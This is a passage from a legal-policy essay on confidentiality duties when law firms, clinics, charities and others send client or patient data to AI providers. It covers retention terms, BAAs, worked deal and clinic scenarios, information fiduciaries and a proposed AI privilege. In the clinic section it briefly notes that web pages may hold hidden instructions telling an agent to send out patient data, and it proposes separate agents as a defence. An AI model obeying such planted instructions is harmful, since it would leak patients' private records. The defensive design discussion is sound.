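| Choose the account and settings | Reasonable efforts; HIPAA's Security Rule | Business accounts without training help; feedback buttons hinder | The settings | That the provider obeys them |
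| Secure contract terms | Opinion 512; business associate agreement (BAA) | Standard BAAs help; a right to change terms hinders | The wording | Performance |
| Obtain consent where needed | Opinion 512; ethics codes and recording laws | Plain terms help; "improving services" hinders | What it told the client or patient | That the provider described its practice accurately |
| Limit access | Reasonable efforts; minimum necessary rule | Folder-level permissions help; all-or-nothing connections hinder | Permissions and its own logs | That the software has no serious flaw |
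| Supervise staff and tools | Rules 5.1 and 5.3; HIPAA's training rule | Administrator logs help; silent model changes hinder | Who used which tool | The provider's supervision of its own staff |
| Recheck when terms change | Comment 8; HIPAA's periodic evaluations | Written notice helps; automatic upgrades hinder | Published terms | That no change went unannounced |
| Act on a breach or legal demand | Duty to inform clients; HIPAA's breach rule | Notice clauses help; secrecy orders hinder | Its own response | That the provider will tell it promptly |

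Most firms should start with an inventory of approved tools, as Workplace Privacy Report, an employment law firm's blog, suggests in its article on Alabama's ethics opinion. The inventory has to include plugins, which can pass text to other companies. OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 for legal work, on 17 September 2026 and announced 26 plugins from legal technology vendors, but named only four. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*, says he asked for the full list and got no answer. A firm does not need the full list if its administrator blocks every plugin the firm has not vetted.

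### What a deployer can verify

A deployer can check nearly everything that happens before the upload but very little of what happens afterwards, though providers sometimes suggest that customers can check more. *Using Claude for Legal Work*, Anthropic's June 2026 guide for lawyers, says that the company's staff read only flagged content, and adds "You can verify this". Customers with Access Transparency can retrieve a log entry for every time a person reads their text. An entry is good evidence that somebody read the text, but an empty log is reassuring only if the customer already trusts Anthropic to record every reading.

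Customer-managed encryption keys provide better evidence, because the customer's cloud company keeps a separate record of each use of the key. A firm could compare the two records and ask about any use it can't explain. But automated scanning also uses the key, so the comparison may not reveal a human reader.

Deletion is just as hard to confirm. In 2025, conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI kept copies under a court order. A deployer could test for leaks by putting an invented client with a unique email address in a document and waiting to see if anyone writes to that address. A message would be strong evidence of a leak, but receiving none would be almost no evidence that the data had stayed confidential.

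Testing the deployer's own controls is more useful. In July 2026 the legal AI company Harvey launched a feature with Intapp to enforce ethical walls. A firm that uses it can ask a lawyer to search for a document that the wall should hide from her. The firm can repeat this ten-minute test after every update.

Deployers should spend more time than they usually do on sorting documents and limiting access, because much of what happens after an upload depends on trusting the provider. A firm that keeps a whistleblower's notes away from the tool doesn't need to know whether the provider's deletion works to protect them.

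### Companies that build on another company's model

Many professionals buy AI through an intermediary such as Harvey, whose product runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Harvey's promises to customers therefore depend on its contracts with those companies.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Covered Models strained this arrangement. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Harvey (2026) told customers that using it involved data practices that "differ from data commitments we made in our existing customer agreements". Harvey therefore left the model off unless a customer chose to turn it on.

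This was a good way to handle the change, because Harvey could not make Anthropic drop the rule but could ensure that no customer came under it by accident. Harvey also created a category for such models. On 1 July, Harvey's *Extended AI Features* (2026) listed Fable 5 as lacking zero data retention (ZDR) and HIPAA compliance, and as subject to possible human review. Administrators control these models through a settings page, so a firm has one place to check.

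The opt-in moves some of the risk to the firm's administrator. If she turns on Fable for a team that wants it, a lawyer whose client forbids retention might also pick it from a menu. The firm should find out whether it can limit the setting to particular users or matters.

Intermediaries often advertise their contracts with model providers. GC AI, which sells a tool to companies' in-house lawyers, says it has zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A buyer should ask which models and features those agreements cover, since neither provider offers ZDR for everything. The company also says its safeguards are what "Rakoff's three-part test asks for". That is wrong, because the absence of a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim in *Heppner*, and ZDR does not remedy that.

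Anthropic's guide for lawyers has a similar problem. It says that disclosing information to a vendor that must keep it confidential waives neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection, and that courts since *Heppner* have applied this principle to AI. In the rulings it cites, the courts protected work product. The claim about privilege is probably right for a lawyer's own use of a business account, but those rulings did not establish it.

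### An acquisition for a client that forbids retention

Suppose a law firm is advising a manufacturer that wants to buy a smaller company. The manufacturer's rules for its outside lawyers, which the firm accepted in March 2024, forbid any vendor to retain its documents. On 9 December 2026, the firm receives 4,000 of the smaller company's contracts. The parties plan to sign and announce the deal on 18 December. The lawyers want to use Claude Fable 5.2 to find change-of-control clauses, which let the other party end a contract if the company is sold.

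Under Anthropic's default terms, the firm would break its client's rule with the first upload. Anthropic would keep a contract uploaded on 9 December until at least 8 January 2027, and one uploaded on 17 December until at least 16 January. Every uploaded contract would therefore be in Anthropic's log on the day before the announcement, when a leak could do the most damage.

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters when the client has made no such rule. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 launch* predicted that the retention terms would be "a giant no on client work", and Legal Tech News' *Nothing to Preserve, Nothing to Waive* (2026) calls for ZDR for every AI system that handles client work. Bar rules do not go that far, and keeping a bakery's lease in a guarded log for 30 days is probably acceptable. Legaltech Hub's *When Zero Data Retention Stops Being Zero* more sensibly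 advises each organisation to weigh the risk against the benefit, and notes that some kinds of legal work will trigger more reviews than others. But here the client's rule decides the question, because Comment 18 lets clients demand more protection than the rules require.

The price of the model hardly affects the choice. If each contract has ten pages of 650 tokens, the set comes to 26 million tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the base price of Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading everything once would cost $260, and a 500-token summary of each contract would add $100. Lawyers who spent five minutes on each contract would need about 333 hours, which would cost about $100,000 at $300 an hour. The options therefore differ mainly in delay, quality and how much the firm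 has to take on trust.

**An older model with ZDR.** Anthropic's Opus models are not Covered Models, so a firm with a ZDR agreement can use them without breaking the client's rule, provided it does so in a workspace where nobody can access Fable. The firm loses some quality. In June, Harvey tested models on long legal tasks and passed a task only if the model got every part right. Fable 5 passed 13.3% and Opus 4.8 passed 10.4%. Both models now have successors, but the gap was small, and both failed so often that a lawyer would have had to check the work of either. Finding one type of clause is also much easier than most of those tasks.

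**The temporary ZDR option for Fable** would give the firm the model it wants, if Anthropic accepts the firm as eligible. Anthropic says the option covers customers' "own internal business applications". Lawyers using a tool inside the firm probably qualify, even though the work is for a client, but the firm should get that confirmed in writing. The firm also needs a substitute ready, because Anthropic can withdraw the option. Anthropic has already had to withdraw a whole model at short notice. Lutkus (2026) reports in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June, for reasons Anthropic attributed to the US government, and returned on 1 July. An interruption that long would continue past the end of this deal.

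A firm that uses Claude through Harvey should ask Harvey whether zero data retention (ZDR) covers its use of Fable 5.2. Harvey (2026) offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 under a "time-bound exemption" in September, before Fable 5.2 existed. Anthropic's current terms let some products built on Claude extend the option to Fable 5.2, but the firm can't assume that Harvey's contract does.

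Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the prompts and answers would stay in the firm's own cloud account. Storage would cost almost nothing, since 28 million tokens of text take up about a tenth of a gigabyte. The firm would have to set up the storage and keys, turn on each protection, and appoint someone to investigate alerts, and it may not finish by 18 December. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks customers to apply through a form and warns that completing it does not guarantee access.

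The client's wording also matters. Amazon or Google would still be storing the text for the firm, and each is arguably a vendor. If the firm already keeps the client's files there with the client's approval, an objection is unlikely. But Harvey says that EFS data may sit in cloud infrastructure "controlled by Harvey or by the customer". If Harvey controls it, a vendor is retaining the documents, which the client forbade.

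The firm could switch to **another provider**. OpenAI offers ZDR with its Private Safety Processing, but the firm would need OpenAI's approval and its own storage for that as well, and it would have to vet OpenAI as a new provider. Sacra's *Security Posture Drives Harvey Adoption*, a summary of a single interview, puts the normal time to deploy a legal AI product at about six months, which is far too long for this deal. But a firm that already has Harvey could switch to one of the OpenAI models Harvey offers after checking that model's terms.

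If the client also wants its documents processed in Europe, the firm may have to use another provider. Harvey said in September that Anthropic offered no regional processing for Fable 5 or 5.1, so all the data would go to the United States. OpenAI can process text in Europe for many of its models, and charges 10% more for those released since 5 March 2026. If a London firm selects the United Kingdom as its region, OpenAI will store the text there but may process it elsewhere.

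If the firm runs a model on its own computer, no provider receives the contracts or can retain them. Suppose the firm has a workstation that can run a 70-billion-parameter model, reading 500 tokens a second and writing 15. It would need about 14 hours to read the contracts and 37 hours to write the summaries. The work would be finished by the weekend if someone at the firm knows how to set up the model. A model of this size will miss more clauses than Fable would, so the lawyers should check a larger sample.

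The manufacturer, as the client, can waive its own rule, and its in-house lawyer might reply the same day. To give informed consent, she needs to know that Anthropic will keep the contracts into January, that Anthropic's staff may read flagged text, and that the firm has alternatives. Once she hears about the alternatives, she may reasonably wonder why the firm is asking. A refusal would do little harm, but she may trust the firm less if it asks for an exception it doesn't need.

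Her consent may not be enough, because the contracts came from the company that her employer wants to buy. Companies usually share such documents under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which may restrict who the buyer and its advisers can share them with and how they can use them. The manufacturer can't waive the other company's rights, so the firm has to read the NDA before sending the contracts to any outside provider, even one that retains nothing.

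If the NDA allows it, the firm should probably start on 9 December with an Opus model under its existing ZDR agreement and ask about Fable 5.2 the same day. If written confirmation arrives in time, the firm can move the hardest contracts to Fable. Without a ZDR agreement, the local model is the safest choice for a deadline this close.

### A clinic whose agent can search the web

Suppose a family clinic uses an AI agent that reads patients' records, drafts letters and looks up drug interactions on the web. A doctor asks whether a new antibiotic is safe for an airline pilot who takes another drug for his transplanted kidney. The agent needs to search only for the two drugs, but it may include the patient's age and job in the search.

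Whether the clinic's contract covers this depends on the provider and on how the agent reaches the web. OpenAI's BAA excludes live web search, and its *Healthcare Addendum* also forbids customers from sending protected health information (PHI) to third-party services. Anthropic lists web search as covered by its BAA, which also covers code that Claude writes and runs, unless that code connects to a network or uses external websites. An agent is therefore within Anthropic's agreement if it finds a drug leaflet with Claude's search tool, but not if it writes a program to fetch the same leaflet, and a doctor who sees only the answer would not know which it did.

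The clinic also needs to check when it signed its BAA. Aptible, which sells hosting to healthcare companies, says that Anthropic's BAAs signed since 1 April 2026 cover an additional way of using the API without ZDR. BastionGPT, a competitor of Anthropic's, also warns that older agreements cover less. In its August review, BastionGPT said that the BAA did not cover Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* now lists Cowork's local mode as eligible on some enterprise plans, so a clinic relying on that review today would have outdated information, even if the review was correct in August.

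Even a covered search can break the minimum necessary rule if it mentions that the patient is a pilot, because his job has nothing to do with how his drugs interact. The simplest solution is to use two agents, one that can read only the records and one that can search only the web. Typing the two drug names into the second agent takes the doctor perhaps twenty seconds. This separation also protects the clinic from web pages with hidden instructions to send out patient data, since the agent that reads them can't open the records.

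The clinic can check much of this itself. It can invent a few patients with unusual names and jobs, ask the agent about them, and look through the record of its searches. If the product keeps no such record, the clinic has a good reason to turn off live search.

### When the terms are not negotiable

The main practical objection to this list is that a small deployer can't secure contract terms. It accepts the provider's standard terms with a click, and the provider can change them later. Even large customers had little protection in June 2026, when Anthropic's new retention rule overrode their ZDR agreements for its best models. OpenAI reserves a similar right to make models ineligible for ZDR, with written notice. On this view, the duty to secure good terms requires small firms to do something only the provider can do.

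Customers acting together have changed a provider's terms, though the objection is largely right about individual negotiation. Anthropic announced EFS twelve weeks after it introduced the retention rule. One of the customer groups that helped design EFS was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. A customer that appears to be Wells Fargo said EFS "gives us exactly what we asked for". OpenAI had previewed its competing system two weeks earlier, so competition probably helped too.

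A ten-lawyer firm has no such influence, but a state bar with tens of thousands of members might. It could negotiate one contract for all of them, including notice of changes, a zero-data-retention option and a reasonable liability cap. Providers have reason to negotiate because they are competing for lawyers' business. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*, counted Microsoft as the fourth large AI company in five months to build products for the legal market when it launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October.

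Medicine shows that a legal requirement can secure confidentiality terms without bargaining, since HIPAA has made the business associate agreement (BAA) a standard document. Anthropic lets eligible Enterprise customers accept one in their settings, with "no sales or legal cycle required". *Anthropic BAA (Business Associate Agreement) for Claude*, published by the chatbot company Chat Data, reproduces the company's signed copy, in which Anthropic agrees that the BAA prevails over any conflicting standard terms. If bar associations required a similar document from every provider that handles client files, a solo lawyer could probably get one just as easily.

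A standard document still leaves the provider some freedom. According to BastionGPT, Anthropic's BAA protects patient data only if the customer follows a 14-page guide, which Anthropic can rewrite without telling anyone. BastionGPT has an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. A clinic should save a dated copy of the guide when it signs and compare it with the current version before turning on a new feature.

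Certification is a weaker remedy. Harvey announced on 5 June that it was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Four days later, it was offering a model on terms that departed from its existing commitments to customers. This was not improper, since the standard does not set a retention period, but it means that a certificate can't replace reading the terms for each model.

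A SOC 2 Type II report is more informative because an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. GC AI, for example, has one. The buyer should check which systems and dates the report covers. An audit of the intermediary will not normally include the model provider's servers, so the buyer needs a report on each company. Few customers could audit either company themselves, but a bar association or a group of hospitals could pay for one independent examination and share the results.

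Model clauses can help small firms that buy from an intermediary, which may be more willing to negotiate than OpenAI or Anthropic. The protective order in *Morgan v. V2X* is a useful starting point because a judge wrote it and Anthropic has praised it. According to Anthropic's guide, the order requires a contract that stops the provider from keeping, sharing or training on confidential data beyond what the service needs, and Anthropic's commercial terms follow the same principle. Yet Anthropic's standard 30-day log for Covered Models seems to exceed that limit, since eligible customers get the same service without the log. A lawyer who borrows the clause should therefore state the permitted retention in days.

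The order also doesn't cover upgrades. A firm could add a clause such as "The supplier will not send our text to a model whose provider retains it or lets staff read it, unless our administrator has approved that model after written notice." Harvey followed much the same practice in June, so other intermediaries would find it hard to call the clause unworkable.

The firm should also consider that damages are often a poor remedy if a provider breaks its promise. If a provider keeps text for 30 days after promising zero data retention, and nobody outside the company sees it, the client may have no financial loss to claim. If a leak ruins an acquisition, the liability cap may limit recovery to a tiny part of the loss. A fixed payment for each breach would remove the need to prove loss, but few providers would agree to one on a cheap subscription.

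Rights that don't depend on proving a loss are more useful. A customer could ask for the right, if the provider changes its terms, to keep the old ones until the subscription ends or to leave with a refund and have its data deleted. It could also ask for the previous model to stay available for 90 days, long enough to finish most deals. These rights cost a provider much less than unlimited liability, so a small customer has a better chance of getting them.

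A solo lawyer may get none of this and still comply with the rules, because they require reasonable efforts, which she can make by sending the provider less. If the provider's terms get worse, she can stop uploading even routine documents, provided she can find out about the change and has another way to do the work.

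## Whether the professional model suits other deployers

A lawyer who cannot get good terms from an AI provider has to send it less information, because she is professionally responsible for what she uploads. A letting agency can use the same account on the same terms but has no such professional duty. In many American states, no specific law stops the agency from putting an applicant's bank statements into a consumer chatbot.

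The argument for extending the professional duties is that people confide in charities, schools, employers and companion apps as well as in lawyers and doctors. They cannot judge what an AI tool does with the information, and they suffer if it gets out. The professions developed their confidentiality rules for people in this position, so similar rules should bind the other organisations. This argument applies well to a debt charity but hardly at all to an employer.

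### Why people hand over their secrets

People confide in chatbots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that an AI account may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have". In *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, Vyas (2026) cites a LexisNexis survey from March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, in which 48% of respondents had used generative AI for help with a legal question. The survey covered lawyers and law students as well as the public, so the figure for the public alone may be lower.

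Much of the information that employers and letting agencies receive comes from people who have no real choice about giving it. An employee hands over a medical certificate because she wants sick pay, and an applicant hands over bank statements because she won't get the flat otherwise. The traditional reason for professional secrecy, that it encourages people to speak frankly, doesn't apply to them. Their lack of choice is a better reason to protect the information, and it supports a duty to guard the documents but not a privilege against producing them in court.

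It is easier to show that people cannot judge the technology. Mireshghallah and Li report that in 2025 Gemini users had to find its privacy controls among those for dozens of other Google services. A July 2025 update gave Gemini access to phone, message and WhatsApp data even if the user had turned off its activity record. Providers still treat such users as having agreed. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy lawsuit because the plaintiff had accepted terms under which prompts might go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). An applicant for a flat knows even less than that plaintiff because she never sees the agency's account.

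The deployer may not understand the tool either. An expert quoted by Healthcare Brew said that companies building health products on another company's model "can't always answer" questions about how the model's owner handles data. A charity with three employees will not do better alone, so it needs the same help as a solo lawyer, such as a standard contract or a shared list of vetted tools.

Disclosure harms some people more than others, and the main danger sometimes comes from the organisation deploying the tool. A worker who tells her employer's HR chatbot about her panic attacks may worry more about her manager than about the provider's log. A duty to keep her words from outsiders would not stop the employer from denying her a promotion because of them. For lawyers, a separate rule, ABA Model Rule 1.8(b), forbids using a client's information to the client's disadvantage without informed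 consent. This rule is part of their duty of loyalty and is the hardest part of the professional model to transfer to other deployers.

### Whom the deployer serves

A lawyer owes loyalty to a client and usually knows exactly who the client is, whereas most other deployers have divided loyalties or openly work for somebody else.

| Deployer | Why people give it information | Whom it serves | Would a duty of loyalty to them fit? |
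|---|---|---|---|
| Debt charity | To get help | The person in debt | Yes |
| Companion app | It invites them to | Its users and its owners | Yes, but it may conflict with how the app makes money |
| School | They have to, though some pupils also want help | Pupils, with obligations to parents | For counselling, mostly |
| Employer | The job requires it | Itself | No |
| Letting agency | They need a home | Usually the landlord | No |

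Before interviewing an employee in an internal investigation, company lawyers explain that they represent the company, not the employee, and that the company can decide to reveal the conversation. An HR chatbot could similarly begin by warning workers that their employer can read whatever they type. This would protect them better than a promise of loyalty that the employer is unlikely to keep.

Some deployers without a professional licence still answer to a regulator. British debt charities need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority to give debt advice, and the authority can withdraw it. American schools that receive federal money must follow a privacy law called FERPA. It lets them share pupils' records with a vendor without the parents' consent if the vendor does work that staff would otherwise do, stays under the school's direct control in its use of the records, and uses them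 only for that work. The ultimate penalty for breaking this law is the loss of federal funding, which is so drastic that few schools can take the threat seriously. State bars, by contrast, can impose lesser penalties on careless lawyers, such as a reprimand.

### Information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to impose professional duties without professional licences. He first set it out in a blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interests. Haupt (2020), in *Platforms as Trustees*, quotes Balkin's definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that has "taken on special duties" about information because of its relationship with the person who supplied it.

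Balkin was trying to solve a problem posed by the First Amendment, which makes it hard for American governments to punish people for passing on true information. Yet a state can discipline a lawyer who reveals a client's secrets, because the lawyer learned them in a relationship of trust. If the law treated digital companies as having a similar relationship with their users, it could restrict what they do with users' information too. In an abstract reproduced in *Fiduciaries* (2020), Balkin bases the companies' duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on users' dependence on them and vulnerability to them. These duties follow the data, so a company may share it only with others that accept the same duties, much as in HIPAA's chain of contracts.

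*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known criticism of the information fiduciary proposal. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that if Facebook's directors also owed loyalty to users, they would have to betray one group or the other whenever their interests conflicted. They also thought a company that makes its money from surveillance and targeted advertising could not be loyal to its users in any serious sense. They feared that the proposal would make people complacent about the companies' size and power, and distract lawmakers from stronger regulation.

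In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), Andrew Tuch answers the point about shareholders by arguing that Khan and Pozen misdescribe corporate law, and that fiduciary law has adapted to similar conflicts in asset management. This seems right. Directors may not break the law to increase profits, so a statutory duty to users would simply limit how the company could make money. Companies that manage pension funds also have shareholders, yet they owe duties to the people whose money they invest.

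Tuch's example is less helpful on incentives. Asset managers have detailed rules and a federal agency that inspects them, so their case supports combining a duty of loyalty with a regulator. A companion app may earn more the longer a lonely user stays, but loyalty would sometimes require it to suggest that he log off and call a relative. Without inspection, few companies would design a product that did this often.

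Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, complains on the TeachPrivacy blog that Khan and Pozen took the idea of information fiduciaries "far too literally". He wanted to borrow and adapt concepts from fiduciary law without applying all of it to technology companies. Harold Feld wrote in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* that no court had yet found anyone to be an information fiduciary, and that the idea's value was as a framework for legislation.

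A legislature would then have to define loyalty. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) discusses whether loyalty should mean obeying people or acting in their best interests. Suppose a man tells a debt charity's chatbot about his gambling and asks it to leave this out of his file. Obeying him means leaving it out, but it may be in his best interests for the adviser to know. Lawyers have centuries of practice with such conflicts, and they can ask the client what he really wants. A narrower rule would be easier to write and enforce. It could prohibit an organisation that invites confidences from using them against the person who gave them, and leave open what else loyalty requires.

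Haupt's comparison with trustees is useful because trustees often have no professional licence. A retired bus driver may look after her nephew's inheritance, and a court can still remove her or make her repay anything she takes. A debt charity could owe similar duties without a new licensing scheme. The charity's breaches would be harder to detect, though, because the nephew can see missing money in the accounts, while a debtor is unlikely to find out that the charity uploaded his letters to an AI tool.

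### A privilege for conversations with AI

A duty of confidentiality would stop a company from volunteering someone's conversations, but a court could still order it to produce them unless a privilege protected them. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats, Altman posted that "something like 'AI privilege'" might be necessary. Roth and Wexler quote his view that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". That September, Altman called for the "same level of protection" and said OpenAI was asking policymakers for it. A privilege would benefit users, but it would also benefit OpenAI, since chat logs can be the main evidence against it in cases such as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

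In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins identifies four features that recognised privileges share: a trusting human relationship, a recipient with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a communication made for the protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. He argues that conversations with AI have none of them.

His point about public benefit is hard to answer. When the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in 1996, nearly every state already had one, and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. Nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots. People already tell chatbots a great deal without a privilege, so it is unclear how much more they would say with one. Vyas replies, in effect, that many users do not realise a legal opponent could obtain their conversations. If so, users may start to hold back as more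 cases make the news, and researchers could measure whether this happens.

Some of Robbins's other arguments are weaker. He says a calculator can compute like an accountant, but nobody proposes a calculator privilege. Accountants have almost no privilege in American federal courts, so the example doesn't show much about machines. He also relies on the lack of an enforceable duty of secrecy, but a legislature could change that, and Robbins wants it to. He proposes short default retention, opt-in consent before a provider trains on sensitive conversations, independent audits, and penalties for companies that misleadingly call chats "privileged". If lawmakers adopted all of these measures, the case for a privilege would be stronger.

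The opposing argument mostly concerns people who cannot afford a lawyer. Vyas cites estimates that low-income Americans get no adequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In 2021, 42% of new federal civil cases involved someone without a lawyer. A tenant who tests a weak argument on ChatGPT may have to show the conversation to her landlord, whereas a company's lawyer can test one on a colleague in private.

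Roth and Wexler think that existing law can protect many of these conversations. They rely on the Kovel doctrine and point out that the client can choose the outsider herself, for example by bringing her own interpreter. On this view, a defendant who has twenty minutes with an overworked public defender could argue that she needed a chatbot to put her story in order first.

This reading of the cases is plausible but ambitious. One federal appeal court has said that the outsider's help must be "nearly indispensable" or serve some specialised purpose. Roth and Wexler reply that a lawyer with unlimited time could learn the client's language, so even the interpreter cases are about a shortage of time. The argument is clever, but nearly every lawyer is short of time, so the test would exclude very little. It also would not help someone without a lawyer. For that person, Roth and Wexler turn to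 work product protection, as does Vyas, who would give a chatbot's replies the strong protection that lawyers' opinions get. Judges could do this without new legislation, but it would protect only preparation for a lawsuit. A tenant who asked whether to sign a lease would not be protected.

A new privilege would also have to address the provider's access to conversations. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that it is hard to justify hiding a conversation from a court while the company can study it for training or advertising. Lawfare criticised Rakoff for treating Anthropic's privacy policy as decisive in *Heppner*, but a legislature creating a privilege would have good reason to consider such policies. It could limit the privilege to services whose providers cannot read the text. Those providers would have little to hand over, so the privilege would mainly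 protect the copies on users' devices.

Arizona came close to passing a much simpler law. The Arizona House of Representatives' *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (2026), known as HB 2410, has one operative sentence, which would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged if the same request for advice would have been privileged when made to a human professional. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, said that people need "a full and frank conversation" to get the best medical or legal advice. He wanted the courts to work out the details (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*).

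The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 in February, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). A Senate committee held it in March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June. The bill would have left courts to decide whether chatbot conversations carried the same exception for clear and imminent danger as Arizona's behavioural health privilege, whether the provider could use the text, and whether the provider had to resist a subpoena. It would not have protected someone in Heppner's position, because federal courts apply their own privilege law in criminal cases.

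Peter Swire, a privacy expert quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, could imagine a privilege in "limited circumstances", where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a lawyer or doctor. The announcement would settle which conversations are privileged. However, some proposed bills conflict with this idea. A model bill from the privacy group EPIC (2026) would prohibit chatbots from claiming that they can give qualified medical or legal advice. New York's S7263, described in AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, would let people sue over chatbot guidance that amounts to practising a profession without a licence. A state that passed either bill would have to make an exception, perhaps for licensed services, before Swire's privilege could apply.

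### When someone may break a confidence

Professional secrecy has exceptions for serious danger. Under Model Rule 1.6(b)(1), a lawyer may reveal what she reasonably believes necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. In most states this disclosure is optional, but a few, including Illinois, require it.

Therapists more often have a duty to act. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many states followed, though some permit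 a warning without requiring it, and the Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt the duty.

AI companies have similar exceptions to confidentiality. Altman wrote that automated systems would look for serious misuse, and that threats to life, plans to harm others and possible massive cyberattacks might go to human reviewers. He compared this to the exceptions to other privileges. Robbins objects that an AI system cannot intervene as a therapist can. But the company behind it can, and OpenAI has contacted the FBI about a user.

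The comparison with therapists is fair as far as the purpose goes, but the method is very different. A therapist hears a threat while treating someone she knows. A provider scans everybody in order to find threats, and most of what it finds will be false alarms. If a fraction b of users are dangerous, and software flags a fraction s of them and a fraction f of everyone else, the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is

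sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning a killing. Software that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 99 people who are planning a killing and about 100,000 who are harmless, so roughly one flag in a thousand is right. These figures are invented, but any search for something so rare has the same difficulty. Novelists, frightened ex-wives and people with intrusive thoughts would make up much of the list. Reviewers would have to read their conversations, and if they wrongly reported 1% of the harmless people to the police, officers would visit about 1,000 innocent people.

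A good reason not to copy *Tarasoff* directly is that a provider would report far too many people if it were liable for every killer it should have spotted but faced no penalty for needless police visits. A better rule would let a provider report a serious and likely threat, and require it to do so only when a reviewer has actually concluded that an attack is likely. The Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, already lets companies disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

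The decision to report a threat should belong to whoever knows the person best, as it does when a lawyer decides about a client. A debt adviser can ask a client what he meant by a threat, so her charity should prefer an account whose conversations the provider's staff do not review, and train its own staff to handle threats. On a companion app, nobody stands between the user and the company, so the company has to decide, but it should not also set the threshold for reporting. Robbins suggests narrow disclosure supervised by a judge. That may be too slow if someone is about to carry out a threat, so the law could allow an immediate report and require the company to justify it to a judge or regulator within a few days.

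The same problem is harder with children. Altman said that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it can't reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reports that a federal bill by Senator Ed Markey would require platforms to alert parents on linked family accounts, and that civil rights groups disagree about the bill. An alert is probably right for most families, but a girl may be suicidal because of what her father does to her, and an automatic message would go to him. A school counsellor can find this out first and call child protection instead. Any duty to alert parents should let a trained person choose to alert someone else.

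### What general law already requires

In Europe, much of the professional model already applies to the letting agency. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, an organisation may use another company to process personal data on its behalf only if that company offers sufficient guarantees of protection. The two need a binding contract under which the processor must:

- use the data only on the organisation's documented instructions
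- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure
- bring in subcontractors only with authorisation and on the same terms
- help with individuals' requests and with data breaches
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- provide the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits

The contract that Article 28 of the GDPR requires with a data processor is very close to HIPAA's business associate agreement, and the requirement applies whether or not the deployer has a licence. Breaking Article 28 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Consumer chatbot accounts do not normally come with such a contract, so an agency that puts applicants' bank statements into a consumer chatbot is probably already breaking the law. If a provider trains on the data for its own purposes, it is no longer just a processor for that use and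 needs its own legal basis.

English law goes further. Since *Coco v Clark* (1969), courts have enforced a duty of confidence against anyone who receives confidential information in circumstances that make the obligation clear, which plainly includes a debt charity. The duty can also cover business secrets, which the GDPR does not. It is less clear whether the charity would breach this duty by sending the information to a provider under a good contract, and few debtors could afford to bring the question to court.

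Protection in the United States is much patchier. About twenty states have general privacy laws that require contracts with processors, but many exempt small businesses, charities and data about employees. Virginia's law, for example, does not cover a debt charity at all. Much of the new legislation concerns chatbots specifically. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 such bills in the states this year.

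California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to tell users that they are talking to software if they might mistake it for a person, and to have a procedure for suicidal users. It excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's own operations, so it does not cover the HR chatbot or the letting agency. It also creates no general duty of confidentiality. Berenji (2026) warns in *California's companion-chatbot law may be creating discoverable records in family law cases* that complying with the law may leave evidence that could be used in a divorce. According to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, compliance also does not protect a company from claims that it recorded visitors without consent.

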